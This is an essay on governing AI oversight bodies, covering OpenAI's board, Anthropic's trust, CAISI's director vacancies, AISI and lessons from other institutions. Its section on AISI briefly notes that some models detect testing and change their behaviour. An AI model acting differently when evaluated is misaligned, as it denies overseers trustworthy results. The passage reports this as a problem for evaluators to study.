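The empty seats probably made Altman's dismissal possible. Four of the six remaining directors voted for it. If the three departed directors had stayed and sided with Altman and Brockman, Altman would have survived by five votes to four. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

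Different members might also have handled the dismissal better. Directors with experience running large companies would probably have commissioned an inquiry first, sounded out Microsoft and found a successor whom the staff respected. They could have told employees that the share sale would go ahead. Toner defends the board by arguing that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had known about the dismissal in advance. This is a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors said so little afterwards.

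OpenAI's directors already had the right to dismiss Altman, so more legal power would not have helped them. But they did not control the people and computers that OpenAI needed. Microsoft supplied the computing power and could employ the staff, so the board risked being left with a company that had almost no employees. Earlier access to information might have made more difference. If the board had employed a few people of its own and had a right to see safety documents without going through Altman, it might have settled its doubts sooner, or gathered evidence that would have persuaded the staff.

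### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A separate group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they would not profit if it released a dangerous model early. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which described it as an experiment that the company was not yet ready to recommend to others.

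The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its appointees became a majority of the board when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic then listed seven directors: Narasimhan, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell.

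When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Trust held a special share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that the Trust elects three of the four directly. It nominates the fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Other shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of those votes.

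If the Trust became convinced that the chief executive was hiding a serious danger, it could not dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could replace its three directors with people who would vote to dismiss him. If the founders' three directors voted against it, the seventh director would decide. That director needed the founders' approval to join the board, and the Trust could not remove that person without the committee's consent.

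Shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic included this provision in 2023 because the design was untested, and set the required majority to rise as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus by the blogger thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust would be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's, when founders and staff are on the same side. It is better placed to resist outside investors who want faster profits.

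Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the Trust, is the only one of the five original trustees from 2023 who remains. When Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, joined, Anthropic named the other members as Shah; Richard Fontaine, who works on national security; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. This protects the Trust from shareholders but gives Anthropic a say in choosing its own overseers.

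None of the Trust's four trustees is an AI safety researcher, though the original group included one, Paul Christiano. Thezvi called the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Economists and lawyers can insist on seeing test results and ask why a release is urgent, but they need someone else to tell them whether the tests were any good. The design provides for five trustees, so the Trust could give the fifth seat to a researcher who can judge the tests independently of Anthropic's staff. A fifth trustee would also prevent two-to-two ties.

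## Vacancies, turnover and dependence on one person

An organisation with a single head can lose its leadership in a day, while a board that loses a member usually has others left. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, lost its director this way twice in 2026. Its public reports almost stopped in the same year, but White House officials ordered the halt while the centre still had a director, so the empty post probably did not cause it. Studies of companies and universities provide better evidence that losing one person can do lasting damage.

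### How CAISSI lost two directors

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department gave the centre six tasks, including testing agreements with AI companies and evaluations of foreign models. The centre's formal job had barely changed by November 2026, when its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

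In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports a milder account from a Commerce official, who said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The Post's explanation is more convincing than the department's, which gives no reason.

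Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over that month. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The order required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design classified tests. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

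A week later, the Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible.

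Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary. This is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called him the next director and mentioned no time limit, though there may have been a private understanding. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well.

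Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI. He had become head of NIST, its parent agency, three weeks earlier and kept that job, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

On 13 August Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why the two directors had gone and why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration itself had told CAISI to study this subject, in its AI Action Plan. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

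On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, a technology news site. According to the report, the administration planned to put three senior officials at the centre, which by then had its present name, CAISSI, under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Burns had left around that time.

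A change of personnel at the White House soon complicated the plan. In November Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross. A person familiar with the decision said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On 24 November CAISSI's page still named no director. By then Raman had been acting director for four months, longer than Fall had held the job.

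### Did the empty post cause the silence?

If the vacancy had caused the silence, the silence should have begun after Fall left. The order of events in 2026 was different:

| Date | Head | What happened to publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Fall | CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model |
| Early June | Fall | White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments |
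| 17 July | Fall | CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model |
| 23 July | Raman, acting | CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, also Chinese |
| About 19 October | Raman, acting | CAISSI published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing |
| 8 November | Raman, acting | The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research |

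The instruction came about six weeks before Fall resigned, so his departure cannot explain it. The centre did not need a permanent director to publish, since it still released an assessment three days after he left.

The silence was also less complete than the Associated Press suggested. CAISI (2026) finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the main findings nine days later, and NIST's news list includes the October guidance. Either the June instruction lapsed within weeks or it allowed reports on Chinese models. Officials had less reason to object to such reports, since both July reports compared a Chinese model with American ones, and Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in cyber tests. But the public still had no new assessments of the American models released that autumn, and Khanna's complaint about propaganda findings concerned the Chinese models.

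Political control is the most likely cause of the halt, and it probably caused Burns's removal too. The Office of the National Cyber Director was also secretive, even though it had a head. In early November it refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework. A non-profit had sued for the documents, and the administration had then reached an agreement over them in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

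The vacancy may be partly a result of the White House taking over much of the director's job, which could have led Fall to leave and good candidates to refuse the post. Neither Fall nor the department has confirmed this. The vacancy could also have prolonged a silence it did not start, because an acting director who also runs NIST has little time to argue for each report. If reports resumed under a permanent director and the same White House rules, that would be some evidence that the vacancy had mattered.

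### Could a closer tie to the White House help?

The Associated Press also reported a more hopeful view, that bringing CAISI's officials closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. CAISI stood to gain from better access, since its tests had little influence on the decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models. In Britain, Jade Leung had shown how useful direct access could be when she advised the prime minister while working at AISI.

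The argument is weaker for funding, because the White House can ask for a larger budget but Congress decides it. A House bill described by Transformer would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the spending committee's ceiling allowed, and write its role into law. The bill's supporters were working through Congress and did not need the centre to move. OpenAI was also asking for more resources for CAISI, but the centre tests OpenAI, so the company has its own interest in who does the testing.

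An organisation that relies on one official for influence can lose it when that official leaves. Cairncross lost his post about a month after the news that CAISSI staff would report to him. Davies may be a better ally, since she has run cybersecurity for large companies, but the staff would have to earn her trust from the beginning.

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried that officials might soften the centre's findings to please AI companies. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a result, but the worry is reasonable because the June instruction shows that White House officials can keep results from the public. A regular meeting with the president, like the one suggested earlier for AISI's head and the prime minister, would be safer, as long as the centre decided whether to publish unclassified findings.

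### AISI changed directors and kept publishing

AISI also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, for about eleven months from September 2025, after Oliver Ilott was promoted. Transformer noted that a government reshuffle had also just brought in a new technology secretary and a new minister responsible for AISI.

The institute kept working and publishing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with CAISI, came out in Beaumont's last weeks in the job. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, and by the end of November the institute had published its letter warning the prime minister about the pace of AI.

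When Beaumont left, AISI thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth", in a statement that UKTN quoted. The staff numbers in its job adverts did not rise in that time, so "growth" may refer to its work or budget. Still, AISI seems to have kept functioning under an interim director.

Several differences could explain why AISI coped better. Beaumont did not have a much larger agency to run at the same time. Ilott was still one level above him and knew the organisation well. AISI had more staff and money. Ministers also wanted it to publish, and this probably matters most, since CAISI's staff too could produce reports without a permanent head. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but AISI shows that having a temporary director is not enough to stop a testing body from publishing.

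CISA, one of the two security agencies in the June order, is much larger but also a useful comparison. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump's second term began. Nick Andersen, its second-ranking official, has been acting director since February 2026 and has generally earned respect from both parties, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. A capable deputy can keep an agency running but cannot replace the people and programmes it has lost, and CISA still deteriorated over two years of layoffs, resignations and programme freezes.

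### What larger studies found

*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), by Christopher Piper and David Lewis, compares American federal agencies whose senior posts were empty with agencies whose posts were filled, using federal executives' own judgements of performance. Executives tended to report worse performance where posts were empty. Their judgements cover many kinds of work that have no common measure of output, but an executive frustrated by a vacancy may also be inclined to rate everything else badly.

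The CAISSI problem arises here too, because a president may neglect an agency and leave its top post empty for the same reason. *Control without Confirmation* (2021), Christina Kinane's study of vacancies from 1977 to 2016, found signs that presidents use empty posts and temporary appointees to pursue their policy aims. An agency that the president wants to shrink might perform badly even with the post filled. Piper and Lewis's result therefore makes it more plausible that vacancies do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the vacancies themselves.

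Deaths give cleaner evidence because nobody chooses their timing to suit the organisation. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide compared Norwegian firms after the deaths of more than 500 founders with similar firms whose founders were still alive. Four years after the death, sales were about 60% lower than they would otherwise have been and employment about 17% lower. The firms were also about 20% less likely to survive the first two years. The damage was larger when the founder was highly educated, and it lasted too long to be only the temporary disruption that follows a death.

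A government institute should expect far smaller losses than these when its director resigns. A founder often owns the firm, guarantees its loans and personally does much of the selling. In a firm of five, the founder is also a fifth of the workforce. AISI's budget does not depend on a personal guarantee from its director, and a director who resigns can brief a successor. The Norwegian figures are more relevant to a new non-profit whose founder raises all the money and knows all the donors.

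The closest evidence for research teams comes from a study of scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, tracked the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was concentrated among co-authors who worked on similar subjects to the dead scientist, and physical closeness mattered less. The co-authors had apparently lost a source of ideas, which a new colleague nearby would not automatically replace.

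If a research director at an AI testing body works closely with 30 researchers, and each becomes 5% to 8% less productive after the director leaves, the body loses the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.4 researchers in addition to the director. Staff who take their agenda from one person could lose more productivity than a university scientist's co-authors, who have their own laboratories. But the loss would be smaller if the director moved to another organisation and could still answer questions.

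Departures can also do some good. Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 leading life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Collaborators published less in the scientist's field afterwards, but outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have hesitated to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive. An institute that has studied one kind of danger for years because its chief scientist thinks it important could similarly benefit from a successor with other ideas.

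### Making one departure less damaging

Key-person dependence is a state in which the loss of one individual would seriously damage the organisation. Suppose an institute has four vital jobs, such as dealing with AI companies and maintaining its main testing software, and only one person can do each. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

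If two people can do each job, a job is left uncovered only when both leave in the same year, which has a 4% chance. The chance that this happens to at least one of the four is then

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%.

This assumes that people leave independently. If an AI company hires a whole team, or a new government drives several people out, the second person will offer much less protection.

A second person must also have the authority to act. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular open-source software projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019). All the core developers had left 315 of them, and 128 of these (41%) survived because new core developers took over. People who had rescued projects told the researchers that their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. They were mostly volunteers, but a deputy who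 cannot approve a report or sign an agreement would face the same problem.

CAISI had two people who might have served as a full-time acting head: Andrew Kane, its chief of staff, who introduced its work in an update from NIST (2026) that March, and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. Either might have given the job more time than Raman could, though Raman's rank may have given the centre more influence in the department. An organisation can avoid making this choice in a hurry by naming a deputy in advance and listing the decisions the deputy may take alone.

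The deputy's time in charge also needs an end date. Andersen was nearing the legal limit on time served as acting head of CISA, although nominating a permanent director could pause the count, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. That limit applies to posts that need the Senate's approval. The Commerce Department appointed Burns and Fall without a Senate vote, so it seems to face no deadline for replacing Raman. Lutnick could set one, for example by promising either to appoint someone within six months or to explain the delay to Congress.

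The strongest evidence for written methods comes from hospitals. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced a standard way for junior doctors to hand over patients at nine children's hospitals, with training and a written summary for each patient. They reported in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014) that errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. They compared the hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. A shift handover also involves much less information than a director's departure, but in both cases the person taking charge needs to know what is unfinished and what could go wrong.

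Written methods may also have helped the testers at CAISI and AISI. They tested Kimi K3 with an existing public set of 41 tasks and a fixed 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and referred readers to earlier reports for the scoring method. None of this depended on what Fall knew. A written method helps less in deciding which danger to test for next, so a director should also record why the institute chose its current priorities and which alternatives it rejected.

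Contacts are harder to pass on. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left office, even though their experience and knowledge of Congress had not changed. Clients had evidently been paying partly for access to that senator.

An institute can reduce this risk by sending two people to important meetings and signing agreements in its own name. CAISI's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic began under the Biden administration and have outlasted a change of president and several changes of director. CAISI also worked with AISI on Kimi K3 in the week Fall left, probably because the technical teams already knew each other. These examples suggest that shared contacts help, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

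All these precautions take time, which small organisations have little of. An organisation with 20 staff cannot train a substitute for everyone. It could begin by asking its director to take two weeks off without answering messages, and then list every decision that had to wait.

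## What good leaders cannot make up for

Deputies and written methods help an organisation survive the loss of its director, but other problems would hold back almost any director. The organisation may lack legal powers or money, its host institution may be able to close it, or its experts may have ties to the companies they check. Safety engineers have long argued that a workplace should depend on people's good behaviour only when no more reliable safeguard is available, and their reasons apply only partly to leaders.

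### How safety engineers rank controls

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks five ways of dealing with a hazard, starting with the most effective. In a print shop whose ink gives off harmful fumes, they might look like this:

1. Elimination removes the hazard. The shop stops printing and publishes online.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink.
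3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the workers. The shop installs ventilation.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, for example through training, rest breaks or shorter spells at the press.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, shields each worker.

NIOSH prefers the first three because they need little human effort once they are in place. Ventilation protects a tired print worker as well as an alert one, while a respirator protects only someone who wears it properly. The two lowest levels are still useful while an employer develops something better, or when nothing better exists.

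The difference between careful workers and a reliable barrier matters most when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose workers handle a deadly material 1,000 times a year. Ordinary workers make a dangerous slip once in every 100 times, and exceptionally careful ones once in every 200. The chance of at least one slip during the year is above 99% for both groups. A barrier that fails once in every 100,000 times reduces the yearly chance of a failure to about 1%.

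In *Human error*, James Reason (2000), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, described a similar choice between a person approach and a system approach to mistakes. Under the person approach, an organisation blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. Under the system approach, it treats mistakes as normal and looks for the conditions that made them likely and the defences that should have caught them. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, a hospital that takes the person approach disciplines the nurse. One that takes the system approach might notice that two drugs come in nearly identical bottles and store them apart.

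Reason's person approach concerns front-line staff, such as nurses and surgeons, but his account of accidents also includes leaders. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are slips by front-line workers. Others are latent failures, which include poor management decisions, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks*. A director who cuts the maintenance budget can open a hole years before the accident, so appointing a better director partly repairs the system.

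### Where choosing a leader belongs in the ranking

NIOSH's hierarchy of controls does not include recruitment. The closest level is administrative controls, which include training, because training and recruitment are both meant to make people behave more safely. In guidance on workers' wider health, NIOSH called measures aimed at individuals "the very last resort". By this standard, choosing a good director is one of the weaker ways to reduce risk.

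But NIOSH made its ranking for employers who know what the hazard is and control the building. Unlike the printer working beside the press, a good head of a governance body may persuade a company to adopt a safeguard equivalent to ventilation, which then protects people no matter who runs the body.

Legal powers also depend more on people's actions than engineering controls such as ventilation do. Good engineering controls need very little action from the user, according to NIOSH, but the EU AI Office's power to demand information achieves nothing until an official decides what to ask for. A law that made every company report serious incidents within a week would depend less on officials' decisions, though someone would still have to read the reports. NIOSH's ranking of controls therefore applies well to automatic duties and technical barriers, but less well to powers that officials may choose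 not to use.

### AISI tests models without legal powers

AISI's leaders cannot order a company to hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models.

This makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses every question about a dangerous virus. The company may have removed the relevant biology from the training data, or it may have left it in and trained the model to refuse. Removing it is much safer, because an attacker who gets round the refusals will find little of use. Testers can try to work out which the company did, but the company could simply tell them.

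AISI has achieved a lot by persuasion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. A legal power to require access could hardly have produced a faster result, but in this case Anthropic was willing to allow the testing. Persuasion is least likely to work on a company that knows its model has a serious fault, which is when outside testing would be most valuable.

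*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists three conditions for accountability, taken from a standard definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. An overseer must be able to see what the other party does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. AISI partly meets the first condition, meets the second only when a company agrees to answer, and does not meet the third.

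The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all three for medical devices that use AI. It reviews the devices before sale, and can order recalls and withdraw its approval. It does not need impressive officials to use these powers. Rost rates its accountability as strong, though he acknowledges that his ratings are one person's judgement. AISI has no power to recall a model, however good its negotiators are.

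Legal powers would not solve everything, however. Some recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost points out that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not resolve this problem. AISI researchers are working on it, and they would need the same skill whatever powers Parliament gave the institute.

### Four people for 189 countries

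The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states but, unlike the treaty that bans chemical weapons, no international organisation to carry it out. It has only an Implementation Support Unit within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in Geneva. The unit described its work in a UN background document on the treaty (2025). Member states created the unit in 2006 and pay all its costs. In 2022 they decided to raise its staff from three to four.

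Those four people have to:

- support the treaty's meetings
- help members to carry out the treaty, and encourage other countries to join
- collect yearly reports on members' laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories
- run a database of requests for help and offers of it

In the best year so far, 113 members sent a report and about two in five did not. The unit can remind the rest, but it has no inspectors to check the reports it receives.

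In the Italian welfare offices described earlier, a manager one standard deviation (SD) better raised productivity by 10%. If the same held in Geneva, a head would have to be about three SD above average to add as much as the fourth post did, assuming that four people do a third more work than three. Only about one leader in 700 is that good, whereas member states could be sure of getting a fourth person if they paid for one. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the unit's work is nothing like processing pensions.

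A persuasive head can also raise money from donors. UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention* puts the EU's contributions since 2006 at more than €14 million. Most of this paid for projects to build developing countries' capacity. Such projects may be valuable, but they bring the unit more work as well as more money.

The treaty's main obstacle is that major changes need every member's agreement, and neither a brilliant head nor ten more staff would remove it. Since 2023 a working group has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty, including how to verify that members comply. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, described the group's August 2026 session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the second morning delegates had agreed on about 90% of the text, but none of it would bind anyone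 unless they agreed on the rest. Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions, and now the United States was resisting a passage that would let donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a new fund. The unit could help by producing revised drafts overnight, but it could not overrule a government. The group scheduled its final session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

Guthrie also notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. If he is right, the treaty has achieved a good deal with almost no staff, since it had no support unit for its first 31 years. But nobody can know how many countries would have built such weapons without the treaty.

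### A host that could close the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed despite having plenty of money and very able people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. Its researchers helped make AI safety an academic subject. It had about 40 staff at its peak. In 2018 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of its host, the Faculty of Philosophy.

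In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), a senior researcher there from 2006, blames its closure on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million was never spent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

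FHI's hiring policy meant that it would shrink quickly if it couldn't recruit. It gave people contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them, which let it take chances on unusual candidates. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts that end at an even rate. About 13 contracts end each year, and if it extends four, it must recruit nine people to stay the same size. Under a complete hiring freeze, it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff in the first year, even if it dismissed no one. FHI's freeze was somewhat looser because the faculty occasionally allowed exceptions.

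The university has explained the closure only in general terms. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Its statement in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. The journalist Tom Ough gives a fuller account in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. He writes that the university told Bostrom it did not have the operational capacity to manage FHI. Bostrom had also asked about a racist email he wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023 and led the university to suspend him for several months. The university replied that the email had played no part in the decision.

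A more diplomatic director could probably have kept FHI open for longer, but would still have needed the faculty's permission for every appointment. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his 2021 resignation letter, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which was similar but more conventional, survived in the same faculty.

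Leaving would have been a more reliable solution. FHI's largest team left the university in 2021, became the Centre for the Governance of AI, and did well. The rest of FHI considered becoming independent or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but they valued their link with Oxford, and Ough reports that none of the plans worked. A founder who accepts a host could negotiate early for the right to leave with the institute's grants and staff. Government bodies rarely have this option. CAISI, for example, could not move elsewhere when the White House began to take control of it.

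### Experts who come from the companies they check

The people who understand advanced AI best have often worked for the companies that make it, or invested in them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth's stake would have grown by a smaller multiple, because issuing new shares dilutes existing owners. He called the choice "expensive" and said it had not been trivial because he had a mortgage.

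After Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, a favourable report on the company could no longer make him richer. But selling shares does not end an investor's old friendships, or the wish to see a company they believed in do well. Having to sell can also put good candidates off, because few people would give up a stake that might make them rich.

Many of AISI's staff could earn far more at an AI company, and they may want to work for one afterwards. A tester who hopes to earn $1 million a year at a company has more to lose by annoying it than most of its small shareholders do, and cannot remove this conflict of interest by selling shares. AISI could require staff to wait before joining a company whose models they have tested, but the longer the wait, the harder it would be to recruit.

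Disclosure is less burdensome than a forced sale, but it works only if someone acts on what they learn. Delegates to the biological weapons talks faced this problem in August 2026 when discussing a panel of scientific advisers. Some worried that declarations of interest would be ineffective without penalties for false ones, and the delegates could not agree whether a country that nominated a dishonest expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has sat on several advisory committees, replied that a false declaration can ruin experts' reputations and lose them future work. This is a good deterrent for experts who want more such work, but a weak one for those about to retire or join a company.

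An institute can also bar staff from testing their former employers' models. If three of a team's eight testers came from the same company, the other five would have to test its models without the colleagues who know those models best. As a compromise, the three could suggest where to look for faults and the five could judge the results. A complete ban on hiring people from AI companies would be worse. The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic, and a government that excluded everyone with such a background would lose many of its best candidates.

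### When trust in people delays a law

A minister who knows and respects AISI's leaders may feel that the risk is being managed well and that a law can wait. Companies have reason to encourage this view, because voluntary testing lets them point to an outside check without giving anyone the power to stop them.

The voluntary system has also lasted well so far, which makes a law seem less urgent. In March 2025 Reich knew of no company that had left the American arrangement, even after a change of president. But if a company does leave, Parliament or Congress might need years to pass a law in response. NIOSH accepts weaker controls while an employer develops better ones, but a weak control that seems effective gives the employer a reason to stop that work.

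Nobody has shown that confidence in AISI, or in any similar body, has delayed a law. Such confidence could instead speed up legislation, since AISI's findings give ministers evidence that a law is necessary. Its letter to Andy Burnham, for instance, helped his case for an international agreement.

A government could guard against delay by deciding in advance what would end the voluntary stage. It might promise to introduce a bill if a leading company refused to let AISI test a new model before release. If the press reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute relied on were correct, three of the four major developers would have triggered such a promise in 2024.

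### The case for relying on people

The hierarchy of controls leaves out where good controls come from. Before a print shop can install ventilation, someone has to realise the fumes are harmful and someone has to design the fans. Reich argues, for example, that a law requiring digital watermarks, hidden signals that identify content made by AI, is "functionally inert" without technical standards, which have to come from experts in the field.

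In a field that changes quickly, rules can also be out of date before anyone enforces them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people used AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly because it is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

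An experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine illustrates the problem. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at The Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator that had tested it only at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would behave elsewhere.

Gardhouse and colleagues also found that the Act contains little about malicious misuse of agents, while its code of practice requires extensive precautions. Outside experts helped write the code after the Act passed, so here expert judgement filled a gap in the law. But the threat of fines under the Act gave companies a strong reason to sign the code.

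Officials may also fail to use the powers they have. An official who would not understand the answer to a technical question is unlikely to ask it, and one who fears a fight with a large company may never issue a fine. Gardhouse and colleagues think that overseeing agents requires deep expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. OpenAI's board did use its power to dismiss the chief executive, but handled it so badly that he was back within days.

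Reason himself did not want to design people out of dangerous work. He argued that high reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with unusually few accidents, try to harness human variability because people can notice and correct problems that no rule covers. A former member of FHI made a similar point in its final report, saying that the institute had depended on "the right (rare) people" and that nobody could recreate it by copying its structure.

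These arguments are convincing for the early years of a new field, when nobody knows enough to write good rules, but less so as a reason to rely on people permanently. Even good selection methods often pick the wrong person, so a government that depends on an exceptional head will sometimes have an ordinary one.

### A skilled head without powers and a weak head with them

Suppose a company's new model has a dangerous flaw. To succeed, a testing body must see the model before release, find the flaw and get the company to fix it. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps. The numbers in the table are invented.

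| Head and powers | Sees the model | Finds the flaw | Gets it fixed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak head, no powers | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Weak head, with powers | 100% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Skilled head, no powers | 80% | 80% | 75% | 48% |
| Skilled head, with powers | 100% | 80% | 95% | 76% |

The weak head who has powers can demand access to every model, but runs a poor testing team and often backs down when a company objects to a fix. The skilled head who has no powers succeeds twice as often as the weak one.

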